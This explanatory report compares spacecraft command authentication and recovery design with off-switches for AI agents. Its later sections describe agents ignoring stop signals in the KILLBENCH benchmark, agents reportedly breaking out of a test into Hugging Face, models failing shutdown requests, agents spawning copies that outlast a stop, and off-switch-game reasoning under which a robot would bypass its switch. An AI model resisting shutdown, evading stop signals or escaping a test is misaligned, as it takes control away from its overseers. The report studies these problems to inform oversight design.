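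The MA28140 signs commands but doesn't encrypt them, so a stranger can still read them. For a reset pulse, proving who sent the command matters more than keeping it secret. Encryption alone would be a poor substitute for signing, because an attacker can alter some kinds of encrypted message without reading them (Savchenko, 2026, *Authenticated encryption for space telemetry*).

### The counter

The authentication counter stops a stranger from reusing a recorded command, because each count works only once. But it also brings back a problem that bypass frames were meant to solve, since those frames must still pass the check on the count.

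Suppose the counter stood at 500 when telemetry stopped. Operators send a reset with count 500 and see no response. If the command arrived, the counter is now at 501; otherwise it is still at 500. They can safely repeat the command with count 500, because the chip accepts that count only once. This removes the risk that a repeated pulse interrupts a computer that is still starting up.

To send a different command next, operators can transmit it with count 501 and then again with count 500. If both copies arrive, the chip accepts exactly one, whichever count is right. In the opposite order, it could accept both. If the chip rejects the copy with count 501, however, that copy becomes valid once the counter reaches 501, and a stranger who recorded it could replay it. Operators can prevent this by sending the chip's dummy command with count 501, which only advances the counter.

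If operators have lost the count, trying all 30-bit values at 1,000 bits per second would take more than 13 years, even with the shortest authenticated command. The chip therefore has a recovery counter in which only eight bits can change. That leaves 256 values, which take less than two minutes to try at 1,000 bits per second and less than three hours at 10. However, if the eight bits start again from zero, an old recording of a command becomes valid again after 256 accepted commands, so operators should keep this counter for emergencies.

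### Shutting out the owner or admitting a stranger

| | The owner sent the command | A stranger sent the command |
|---|---|---|
| The decoder accepts it | Recovery can go ahead | The stranger can reset or turn off equipment |
| The decoder rejects it | The owner is locked out | The lock has worked |

A stricter lock usually moves errors from the top right of the table to the bottom left. A spacecraft can lose its key if a power failure wipes the memory that holds it, and the ground can lose its copy through a failed disk or careless record-keeping over a long mission. On Galaxy 15, a complete loss of power restored the command unit, but it would also have erased any key in ordinary memory.

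Designers have three main ways to let the owner back in.

| Remedy | How the owner gets back in | What a stranger needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed recovery key | Signs commands with a key in permanent memory | A copy of that key | Nobody can change the key after launch |
| Unprotected emergency mode | Sends commands without a signature | The command format, a transmitter and a spacecraft in that mode | A fault can open the lock to everyone |
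| Timed return to a default key | Waits for a timer to run out, then signs with the default key | A copy of the default key and a long break in the owner's commands | The spacecraft may not survive the wait |

The MA28140 chip holds two keys, a programmable one in rewritable memory for normal work and a fixed one in read-only memory for start-up and emergencies. The command that selects the fixed key carries a signature made with that key, so it works even if the programmable key is corrupt. Another command copies the fixed key over the damaged one. Operators can then replace the copy five octets at a time, which takes at least 74 commands, or about 34 seconds at 1,000 bits per second. Operators never transmit the new key itself, because the chip calculates each piece from the command it receives.

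Anyone with a copy of the fixed key can take control in the same way at any time. The owner has to keep the key secret while making sure someone can still find it 20 years later. Keeping two copies in separate safes is a reasonable compromise.

A timed return to the default key reduces the harm if that key is stolen. Suppose a hardware command-loss timer makes the decoder accept the default key only after 12 days without a valid command, the period NEAR used for its last timer. While the owner keeps sending commands, a thief cannot use the default key. But the thief could make the timer run out by jamming the owner's commands.

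An unprotected mode is the simplest remedy and works even if every copy of every key is gone. Suppose a mission has a 1% chance of losing its normal key or count, and a 5% chance that the fixed key is also unavailable when that happens. The fixed key then reduces the risk of a permanent lockout to 0.05%. If there is a 0.1% chance that a stranger copies the fixed key and uses it, the total risk is about 0.15%. An unprotected mode would be better only if the chance of an intruder using it were lower than that. The owner can reduce the chances of losing the normal key or count and the fixed key with good record-keeping, but has little influence over who tries to get in.

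### The argument over switching cryptography off

The Aerospace Corporation advises against any mode that lets someone disable cryptography on the command link. SPARTA, its catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them, calls this "crypto-bypass mode". SPARTA's *A.6.7* warns that a spacecraft in safe mode may accept commands it normally doesn't process and may have many of its protections disabled. If safe mode also turns off authentication, an attacker only has to provoke a fault that triggers safe mode, rather than defeat the authentication. SPARTA therefore recommends checking that safing procedures don't make a spacecraft more vulnerable.

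LightSail, AIM and Galaxy 15 all lost contact or command through faults, not intruders. An authentication unit is one more part that can fail, so operators have good reason to want a way to bypass it. The MA28140 has an input that turns authentication off, permanently or during flight, and frees the chip if the unit gets stuck. If a pulse line from the same chip drives that input, the command to turn off the stuck unit has to pass through that unit. A line from the spacecraft's other decoder avoids this problem, and the command still needs a valid signature.

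Distance also makes it harder for strangers to command a spacecraft. Commands to Voyager need a 70-metre antenna, which very few strangers have. NASA lets missions more than 2 million kilometres from Earth limit protection of the radio link if encryption or authentication would be a serious burden and the threat is low. A satellite in low orbit has no such barrier, and distance doesn't protect any spacecraft from someone who gets into the control centre and uses the owner's antenna.

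SPARTA accepts critical commands for emergency access if the mission restricts who can send them, and suggests measures such as an additional passphrase or a special footer on the command. It also requires that commands for shutting down subsystems leave recovery paths intact. A fixed recovery key that the decoder checks in hardware satisfies both positions in most cases. The remaining disagreement is about what to do after every key is lost. For a satellite near Earth, the case for an open mode is weak, because the mode helps anyone who can transmit to the satellite as much as it helps the owner.

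### What current rules require

The 2022 revision of NASA's standard, which NASA lists as active, requires projects to protect the "command stack" with encryption, from the operations centre to the execution of the command on the spacecraft. Its suggested exceptions do not include "hardware commands", its term for hardware-decoded commands, so the requirement covers them too.

If the main link uses encryption, any backup link must at least use authentication. NASA says this is needed to balance control of the spacecraft against the ability to recover it. In the standard, NASA also tells missions to treat certain command details as sensitive, such as hardware commands and the bit patterns of critical commands. This secrecy helps only a little, because anyone listening can see the patterns of unencrypted commands. Numbering the frames is not enough either, according to NASA, because a stranger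 can work out the next number.

The international rules leave more to each mission. The CCSDS link-security protocol adds a header and a trailer to the data in a frame to provide authentication, confidentiality or both, according to a draft (CCSDS, 2021). *Space Data Link Security Protocol* (CCSDS, 2024) lets users select the services they want and makes authentication the baseline for commands. The protocol therefore protects a mission's pulse commands, which are its most powerful, unless the mission exempts the channel that carries them.

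Goddard's 2026 standard protects the entire frame, so a pulse command gets the same protection as any other. The ground encrypts and signs the frame, then adds error-correcting code so the spacecraft can repair noise damage before it checks the signature. This order also helps operators find out why a command failed. If error correction succeeds but authentication fails, somebody may have tried to send a false command. Noise can cause the same result, though, because the older code usually misses three wrong bits in a block, as the earlier simulation showed. Operators also need working telemetry to see which step failed.

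Two further proposals from 2026 deal with emergencies. Savchenko's design protects emergency telemetry, not commands, but it faces the same trade-off. Each message carries a counter and a time, and the receiver rejects any message more than two seconds old, so a faulty onboard clock can cause genuine distress messages to be rejected. Savchenko proposes that the ground then rely on the counter alone until the clocks agree again. The design uses a shared key instead of digital certificates because the services that verify certificates may be out of reach in an emergency. *The 'scsp' Uniform Resource Identifier (URI) Scheme* (2026), an Internet-Draft, covers commands and reserves a key slot labelled "Master Emergency". This proposal, which is not a standard, takes the same approach as the MA28140's fixed key.

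### Mistakes with a valid key

A signature shows that the sender had the key, but it doesn't stop an operator with a valid key from sending the wrong command, for example by selecting line 36 instead of line 37. In 2023, Voyager 2's own operators mistakenly sent a command that turned its dish away from Earth.

Ground software can prevent some mistakes by having operators choose "computer B on" from a list instead of typing a line number. It can also compare the command with the latest telemetry and block "computer B off" while B is the only computer running. SPARTA recommends that the spacecraft make such checks before it accepts a hazardous command, but on this channel most of them have to happen on the ground.

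Designers can wire the spacecraft so that a dangerous action requires two pulses on separate lines, one to arm a relay and one to trigger the action. A single wrong line number then does no harm. This protects much less against a wrong procedure, because an operator who follows it will send both pulses.

Test commands left in the database are another source of mistakes, because operators may not know they exist. The Aerospace Corporation traces the problem to manufacturers that reuse a spacecraft design and its old command set. The new owner never requested or tested these commands, so nobody knows their effects. SPARTA recommends deleting test commands that the flight doesn't need from the flight database. This stops operators from sending them from the database by accident, but the wire remains, so a stranger who gets past authentication or an operator who mistypes a raw instruction can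 still send a pulse on it. Disconnecting the wire before launch is safer.

Sending a pulse to the healthy unit is probably the most likely mistake during a recovery, when operators are under pressure and telemetry is poor. Suppose computer A has frozen, B is starting up, and an operator turns off B by mistake. If the spacecraft follows the ECSS rules described earlier, a pulse on B's "on" line undoes the error, but B has to start up again. If operators confirm that B is working before they turn off A, at least one computer always has power.

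Operators should also send one instruction per packet when they are unsure. The MA28140's pulse unit has no abort command. Once it accepts a packet, it carries out every instruction and ignores new pulse commands until it has finished. A packet that filled an authenticated segment could hold 115 instructions, which would take about two and a half minutes to run with a 10-millisecond time unit and the longest pulse setting.

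SPARTA recommends that the spacecraft verify two independent cryptographic approvals before executing an irreversible command. This protects against a stolen key, a dishonest employee or a careless one. The MA28140 checks only one signature per command, so a mission using it would have to arrange the second approval on the ground, where a person who controls the signing equipment could bypass it. It is better to keep irreversible commands off the direct channel, which the ECSS rules largely do.

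Every approval takes time, and an approver may be unavailable. If each person is available 95% of the time and absences are independent, two required approvers are both available only about 90% of the time. If any two of three people can approve, enough approvers are available about 99.3% of the time. Low-orbit contacts typically last 5 to 15 minutes. If each approval takes four minutes, operators can send only two approved commands in a 10-minute contact, so a six-command recovery takes three contacts. They can save that time by approving the whole procedure beforehand, including what to do after each possible result.

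SPARTA's *AC-17(4)* recommends pauses that match the contact times, so that operators can confirm one effect before they continue. It also recommends that these controls still allow essential recovery actions. SPARTA would block hazardous procedures when the spacecraft cannot record them, but allow the actions needed to make it safe. Ground software needs a similar exception, because a rule that blocks "computer A off" until telemetry confirms that B is running will also block the command when telemetry has failed and turning A off is the right action. Operators then need a documented override, preferably one that requires a second person and shows exactly which check they are skipping.

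## What would the same arrangement look like for an AI system?

An off-switch is any means by which people can halt an AI system. A hardware-decoded command has the opposite aim, which is to get a spacecraft working again. But like a command decoded by flight software, an off-switch may not work if it depends on the system that is failing.

### What each off-switch depends on

Most of these AI systems are agents built on language models. A language model is a very large set of numbers that specialised chips, called AI accelerators, use to calculate text. An ordinary program around the model gives it information, reads the text it produces and carries out the actions described there, such as opening a web page. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how people can interrupt AI systems, the program and the model usually run on different firms' servers.

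People can put a request to stop in the text that the model reads. They can have the operating system end the agent's program, whatever text the model produces. They can also cut a server's network connection or power from outside. Chip designers could build in a lock that stops the chip from calculating unless it has recently received permission.

| Means of stopping | What must work | What can fail without blocking the stop | What may continue afterwards |
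|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the text the model reads | The agent's program, and a model that complies | Nothing in the agent itself | Everything, if the model ignores the request |
| Operating system ends the program | The operating system and the access rules that protect it | The model and the agent's program | Copies of the program on other machines |
| Server or network cut off from outside | The provider's control system, or a switch and someone to use it | All software on that server | Programs on other servers |
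| Lock in the chip | The lock's circuits, and an authority that withholds permission | All software on the machine | Work on chips without a lock |
| Hardware-decoded command | Receiver, decoder, pulse unit, relay and power | Flight software | Equipment that the pulse line does not reach |

A hardware-decoded command falls between cutting off a server from outside and locking the chip itself. It needs a signal to arrive, as the server cut-off does, but fixed circuits carry it out, as they would with the chip lock. The closest equivalent in a data centre is probably the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that can switch a server's power off and on while the main processor is frozen. The controller runs its own program, so it is slightly less independent than a pulse unit.

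A more independent way of stopping an agent does not necessarily stop it more completely. Perez lists six places where people can halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. A halt at any one of them is partial. If the model stops producing text, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the program loses one tool, it may try another. None of these halts can recall a payment or message that the agent has already sent. A spacecraft is simpler to stop, because one computer is normally in control and a pulse to its power relay stops it.

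According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the idea of simply switching a system off assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI had the most direct means of stopping the agents, but didn't know during the intrusion that it needed to use them.

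### A stop signal that the model has to read

KILLBENCH, a benchmark from the South Korean university POSTECH, tests the weakest arrangement in the table. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, placed text on websites to halt agents that were carrying out harmful tasks there. The site's owner has no access to the agent and can influence it only through this text, which has to be processed by the same model it is meant to stop.

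The current version uses 550 malicious prompts, made by combining 55 harmful requests with ten ways of disguising them. The requests cover eight kinds of harm, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for weaknesses. Lee and colleagues tested four types of agent: one that processes only text, one that also processes images, one instructed to ignore stop signals on web pages, and one whose model was altered to remove its refusals. Each used one or more of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3. The signal was always on the second page the agent visited, so every agent that hadn't already refused the task received it. In real use some agents would never load that page, so the results are an upper limit.

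The benchmark compares four signals:

- AutoGuard is hidden text that a learning algorithm chose from 100 candidates, with the aim of leading the model to conclude that its task is illegitimate.
- The injected command is a handwritten order to stop, in the style attackers use to hijack agents.
- The legal notice cites real computer-misuse laws.
- The optimised string is a sequence of characters that an algorithm tuned to provoke refusals.

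| Signal | Agents that halted at once after reading it, average of all set-ups | Malicious GPT-5.2 runs that the signal halted | Harmless tasks that GPT-5.2 still completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Injected command | 46.3% | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The first column leaves out agents that refused before they reached the signal, while the second counts every run. Lee and colleagues included the 250 harmless tasks in the last column to check whether a signal stops only the agents it should, and none of the signals did. The injected command halted about half of the malicious runs but also ruined nearly all the harmless ones. A pulse unit avoids this problem because the address and line number in the command select the target, whereas text on a web page affects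 any agent that reads it.

Halting rates varied widely by model. Averaged over the four signals, 46.2% of GPT-5.2 agents halted after reading the signal, compared with only 8.9% of agents based on Gemma4, an open model from Google. The highest single rate was 98.1%, for AutoGuard against an image-processing agent based on Grok-4.3. When the agent's own instructions told it to ignore stop signals, the average rate fell to 16.4% for AutoGuard and 7.7% for the injected command. The legal notice halted 0.16% of agents based on the altered model.

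Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and tested the harmless tasks on GPT-5.2 alone. They measured whether agents halted, not whether the harm occurred, and tested no other kind of external stop. The results therefore provide little evidence about switching off a server, but they do show that this kind of signal is least reliable against an agent that someone has prepared to ignore it, which is when people would need it most. LightSail's reboot command had a similar weakness because the frozen processor had to carry it out.

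### A lock in the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting the off-switch inside the accelerator. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware governance mechanisms and classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Cutting off a cloud customer's access, by contrast, is already common practice.

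The design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls one simple function that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data. Every block works independently, as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is 0, so the function it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a random number of 128 bits.
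3. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks, and the chip's owner passes them to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
4. If the authoriser approves, it signs each number with a secret key. The signature is a licence for that block and that number only.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer wired into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
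6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches 0, the function stops until another licence arrives.

Like the counter in the MA28140 decoder, the random number prevents someone from reusing a recorded licence, because the old licence does not match the new number. Petrie puts the chance of an accidental match at about 1 in 10²⁵ after 36 trillion licences, which is how many a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would use in five years at two licences per block per day. Unlike the MA28140, the main design stores no secret on the chip, because the chip checks signatures with a public key, which cannot be used to make them.

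A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 accelerator. Using many blocks matters because an attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. If an attacker has a 99.9% chance of defeating any one block and the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating all 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000.

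But identical blocks, like identical receivers, can share a design mistake that could open all of them at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on one chip. Some blocks could use a stored counter instead of random numbers, and others could use a different kind of cryptography or a long list of secret bits with no cryptography.

Petrie would make the chip stop when it lacks permission, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The main purpose is to make stolen or diverted chips useless. A thief normally has to unplug a chip to move it, and the chip's allowance is 0 when it powers on again. A legitimate data centre also needs new licences after every power cut.

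The lock is much less suited to an emergency stop. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not halt legitimate work. If the authoriser tops up each chip every day to three days of normal use, the owner can lose contact for two days without any effect, but a chip keeps running for two to three days after the authoriser decides to stop it. The lock also does not distinguish between programs, so a licensed chip can run dangerous models as well as harmless ones. Petrie suggests later versions could permit only approved models or tasks.

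Petrie lists these obstacles:

- Chips take years to design and manufacture, and new ones take even longer to displace the old.
- The leading accelerator designers would have to support the idea and do a considerable amount of work.
- The chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, which may worry the owners of data centres that keep their machines off the internet to prevent leaks. (At 16 bytes per number, 10 kilobytes covers only about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160.)
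- Outsiders can trust the lock only after a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and the handling of keys.
- The blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout, and a flaw in them could stop legitimate use.

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. Until then, most accelerators would have no such lock.

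### Running by default and stopping by default

A spacecraft keeps running until a command or a fault stops it, whereas Petrie's chip stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission to run. Like the chip, a command-loss timer acts when expected messages stop arriving, but it is meant to restore contact, so the spacecraft keeps operating while it tries other receivers.

| Situation | Runs until told to stop | Stops when permission lapses | Command-loss timer |
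|---|---|---|---|
| The link fails and the system is healthy | Work continues | Work stops for no good reason | Work may be interrupted, and a good receiver may be swapped for a bad one |
| The link fails and the system is doing harm | The harm continues | The harm ends when the allowance runs out | The harm continues until the timer expires, and longer if the response does not cure it |
| The authority loses its keys for good | Work continues without control | Every chip stops permanently | The timer expires, and the search for a working link finds nothing |
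| The link works, but nobody notices the harm | The harm continues | The harm continues if renewals are routine | The harm continues, because routine commands restart the timer |

Galaxy 15's transponders stayed on for months because the satellite kept running by default. Stopping by default would have turned them off, but if that default had covered the whole satellite, it would also have shut down the pointing and power control that kept it intact.

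The last row matters because stopping by default protects against a lost link but not against inattention. If a computer approves every renewal automatically, the chip in practice runs until someone intervenes. Voyager's timer has the same weakness, because operators send the weekly command that restarts it whether or not they have checked every instrument.

The choice between the defaults depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the yearly chance that permission lapses on a healthy system, and *C* the cost of that stop. Let *q* be the yearly chance that the system has to stop but no command can reach it, and *H* the harm if it continues. Stopping by default is cheaper when

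*qH* > *pC*.

Suppose *p* is 2% and *C* is $50 million, so needless stops cost an average of $1 million a year. If *q* is 0.1%, stopping by default is worth it only if *H* is more than $1 billion. For most spacecraft, *C* is the loss of the whole mission and *H* falls mainly on the owner, which favours running by default. For an AI system that could do serious damage to strangers, *H* may be large enough to favour stopping by default, although *q* is very hard to estimate.

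Designers can also use different defaults for different functions. Intelsat's 21-day shutoff, for example, affects only the transponders. An AI developer could likewise let an agent's permission to make payments or change files expire every day while the model continues to answer questions.

### The dispute over exported chips

Governments are interested in chip locks mainly because of export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, but sellers have little control over where a chip ends up once it has left the factory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that unlock a fixed amount of computing. When a licence expires, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. Ansari describes a version that would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

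A simpler version could be ready sooner. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, proposed putting the licence check in the chip's firmware, the small program built into the chip, and estimated that some existing chips could support this within a year. A determined attacker could defeat this check by tampering with the hardware, which is one reason the later design uses thousands of blocks.

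Ansari thinks the main objection is political. Whoever can disable chips remotely has power over every country that depends on them, and many governments will not accept that. Some proposals would require several countries to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but according to Ansari nobody has worked this out in detail.

Nvidia, which makes the H100, rejected the idea in August 2025. In a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile actors could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. But chipmakers could also gain from locks, since they might be allowed to sell locked chips to customers otherwise barred by export rules, according to Petrie's 2024 paper.

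Reber's objection applies most strongly to the keys. Thousands of separate blocks make a chip hard to unlock by tampering, but anyone who steals the signing key can issue unlimited licences. If an attacker destroys every copy of the key, every chip that depends on it stops working permanently. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it, and they don't help a buyer whose main worry is that the legitimate keyholder will refuse to renew licences.

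### What the law requires

The best-known legal requirement is Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, a category the Act defines by use. It requires that the people overseeing such a system can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The developer has to build in the stop mechanism, and the organisation using the system operates it. Perez points out that no public authority has any power over the button and that the Act does not define a safe state. The EU has postponed these duties, and the first now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

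The wording does not settle which kind of off-switch is enough. Either a button that ends the program through the operating system or one that cuts the server's power would seem to qualify. The Act's introductory recitals go a little further, calling for built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override, which would rule out a stop that is only a request to the model. The spacecraft standards are much more specific, requiring a command path that works without the onboard software.

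Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these apply to a system in operation:

- The EU AI Act requires the stop procedure described above.
- An older South Korean law lets the heads of central government agencies require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Companies must comply unless they have good cause not to.
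- Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets state agencies order a suspension.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit the service's functions or stop providing it. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to stop a running system. None of the 40 instruments in the survey covers the servers, chips or power supply an agent runs on, so none requires anything like Petrie's lock.

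The United States has no federal law of this kind. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill two House members introduced in July 2026, would be the first to give a US authority power over a running system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that it would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. Developers would have to keep the ability to stop new requests, restrict users, reduce computing power or shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order such steps after certain incidents, for example if a system's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

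The company would carry out the order on its own servers, so the government would not hold a switch. This is the third arrangement in the table at the start of this section, but it also depends on the company's cooperation. To encourage cooperation, the bill sets fines of up to $20 million a day for violating an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He also expected companies to do only the legal minimum. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified.

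A government order can already stop a model for everyone if the developer runs it on its own servers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not restore full access until 1 July. The order was an export-control measure, not a power designed for stopping models, but like the injected command in KILLBENCH, it stopped far more than its target.

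*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a list of research priorities to which more than 100 participants from 11 countries contributed at a conference in April 2025. It defines an off-switch as a mechanism "that allows for the effective shutdown of a system", and names two difficulties that a spacecraft operator would only partly recognise. An AI system may be spread over many machines, and it may be doing something critical, such as driving a car, that another system has to take over when it stops. The paper also mentions hardware that would halt jobs that fail an authentication check, and describes the engineering needed to build and integrate it as the main barrier.

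## What changes when the system can anticipate its own shutdown?

A frozen flight computer does nothing to avoid the pulse that resets it, but an AI agent might try to avoid a shutdown if it can predict one and has a goal that the shutdown would interrupt. Nobody designed the spacecraft channel to withstand such resistance. Even if the agent doesn't resist, an AI off-switch has to deal with a system that can run in many places at once, can do harm while it appears to work normally, and may have to stay off once it has stopped.

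### A fault does not look for a way around the switch

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero has no information about the people who can turn it off and no way to stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on them. Shutdown is less certain for an agent that can disable its own switch, copy itself to another server or make threats, because it also depends on the agent's goal, meaning the result the agent acts as if it were trying to reach. Many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it cannot finish its task once it has stopped.

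A stop needs more protection if the system can anticipate it and search for ways around it. Suppose a stop has 20 weak points and its designers have protected 19 of them. A random fault that strikes one of the 20 has a 5% chance of hitting the unprotected one, but an agent that tries all 20 will find it. NEAR's engineers could reasonably set aside failures they judged too unlikely, but that judgement is much less useful if something is searching for the unprotected point.

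The best response is to give the system no route to the switch. If no wire or program connects an agent to the relay that cuts its power, its goals cannot affect the relay, just as MuZero's goals do not affect the people who run it. Spacecraft do not always meet this condition. ECSS standards let flight software use the same pulse lines as the ground. This is harmless when the software has frozen, but it would let a capable agent undo the stop. The people who decide whether to press the switch are also a route, because an agent that communicates with them can mislead or threaten them.

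Another reply is that AI systems may not resist shutdown at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that staying in operation helps with many goals but denies that resistance follows. An agent's other goals, including respect for people's wishes, may outweigh the benefit of continuing. Thorstad is mainly concerned with catastrophes, which would also defeat many of the goals an agent might have. Current models do not settle the question. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found that seven of them together failed to comply with between 0.8% and 3.6% of verifiable stop requests, depending on the setting, and that no model complied in every scenario, whereas a switch that cuts the power does not depend on the model's compliance.

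### One spacecraft, many copies

A spacecraft has one set of relays, and its operators know where each wire goes, whereas an AI system can run as many copies, and an agent can start other agents. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) therefore treats an agent's decision to obey a stop request separately from whether the agent and everything it has started have shut down. An agent could obey every request while disobedient agents it had created earlier continued its work.

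Spare computers make a spacecraft easier to recover, but the same kind of redundancy can make a harmful process hard to stop, even with a reliable switch. Suppose the switch stops any one copy of the process 99.9% of the time, and the failures are independent. With 100 copies, there is about a 10% chance that at least one keeps running. With 1,000 copies, the chance is about 63%.

Copies are less of a problem if they share hardware that people control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, disconnecting a model, revoking its permissions or shutting down its machines is often a practical and effective safeguard when it runs on known infrastructure. Cutting power to one server stops every copy on it, so designers need fewer switches if they limit where copies may run. However, a developer cannot switch off stolen copies or downloaded copies of a publicly released model.

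### Harm that looks like normal work

Operators usually notice when a spacecraft goes silent, because they expect its signal at a known time. An AI system may produce normal-looking output while it does something harmful. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report that August. OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July, too late for an off-switch to prevent it.

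The contrast with spacecraft is limited, because flight software can also reject valid commands while its telemetry stays normal. Galaxy 15 kept broadcasting for months after it stopped responding to commands. Spacecraft engineers handle such cases with watchdogs and command-loss timers that act without waiting for a person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly suggests that automatic limits or precautionary shutdowns for AI could act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause.

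A good warning sign is hard to find. A watchdog only checks whether a signal arrived on time. Harmful behaviour has no such simple test, so an automatic monitor will make mistakes. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000 will raise about 1,009 alarms a day, of which fewer than 1% are real. If every alarm shut down the whole service, the service would hardly ever run. Designers can instead let an alarm pause one agent or one task, and reserve the full stop for stronger evidence. Waiting for that evidence delays the full stop, which is a problem when the harm is spreading quickly.

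### A stop that has to hold

Operators reset a flight computer to get it working again, but restarting an AI system may restart the harm. A language model's behaviour comes largely from its stored numbers, so a fault in them survives a reset, as stored faults do on a spacecraft. In that case, the switch has to keep the system off until people have changed it or decided that it is safe.

A latching relay can easily keep the system off, but it is harder to ensure that people leave it off. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but no workable alternative, so every hour of shutdown disrupts a service that people need. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests three ways to reduce this disruption: independent fallback systems, staff who keep the necessary skills, and tested changeover procedures. A second copy of the same model is a poor fallback because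 it probably has the same fault.

### The off-switch game

An outside switch works whether or not the system cooperates, but designers would also like a system that leaves its switch alone when it could disable it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a rational machine would do so. In their model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. It has three choices:

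- It can act at once, which bypasses the human. Disabling the off-switch is one way to do this.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either allows the action or switches the robot off.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The robot cannot tell which, but the human can. If the robot acts at once, the average value is

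0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If the robot defers to a human who never makes a mistake, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so the average payoff is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The off-switch is valuable to the robot because the human's decision contains information that the robot lacks.

Now suppose the human errs with probability *e*, whichever kind of action it is. An error blocks a good action or lets a bad one through, so deferring is worth

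0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

This is more than 4 only when *e* is below one third. If the human is less reliable than that, the robot does better by its own standards when it bypasses the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This human allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. With *β* = 10, the human blocks the good action in the example about 27% of the time and allows the bad one about 12% of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.4, so the robot still defers.

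A switch that trips at random gives the robot no reason to keep it. If the switch has a probability *q* of tripping for reasons unrelated to the action, such as lightning (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example), deferring is worth 4 × (1 − *q*), which is never more than 4. The robot's willingness to keep the switch therefore depends on its estimate of the person in charge. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a balance between the robot's confidence in its own decision and its confidence in the human's. The robot may process data faster, but the human knows their own values.

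### When the machine is certain

The more certain the robot is that its action is good, the less it gains by asking. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20 and only the robot's estimate changes.

| Estimated chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Deferring is better while the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
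| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
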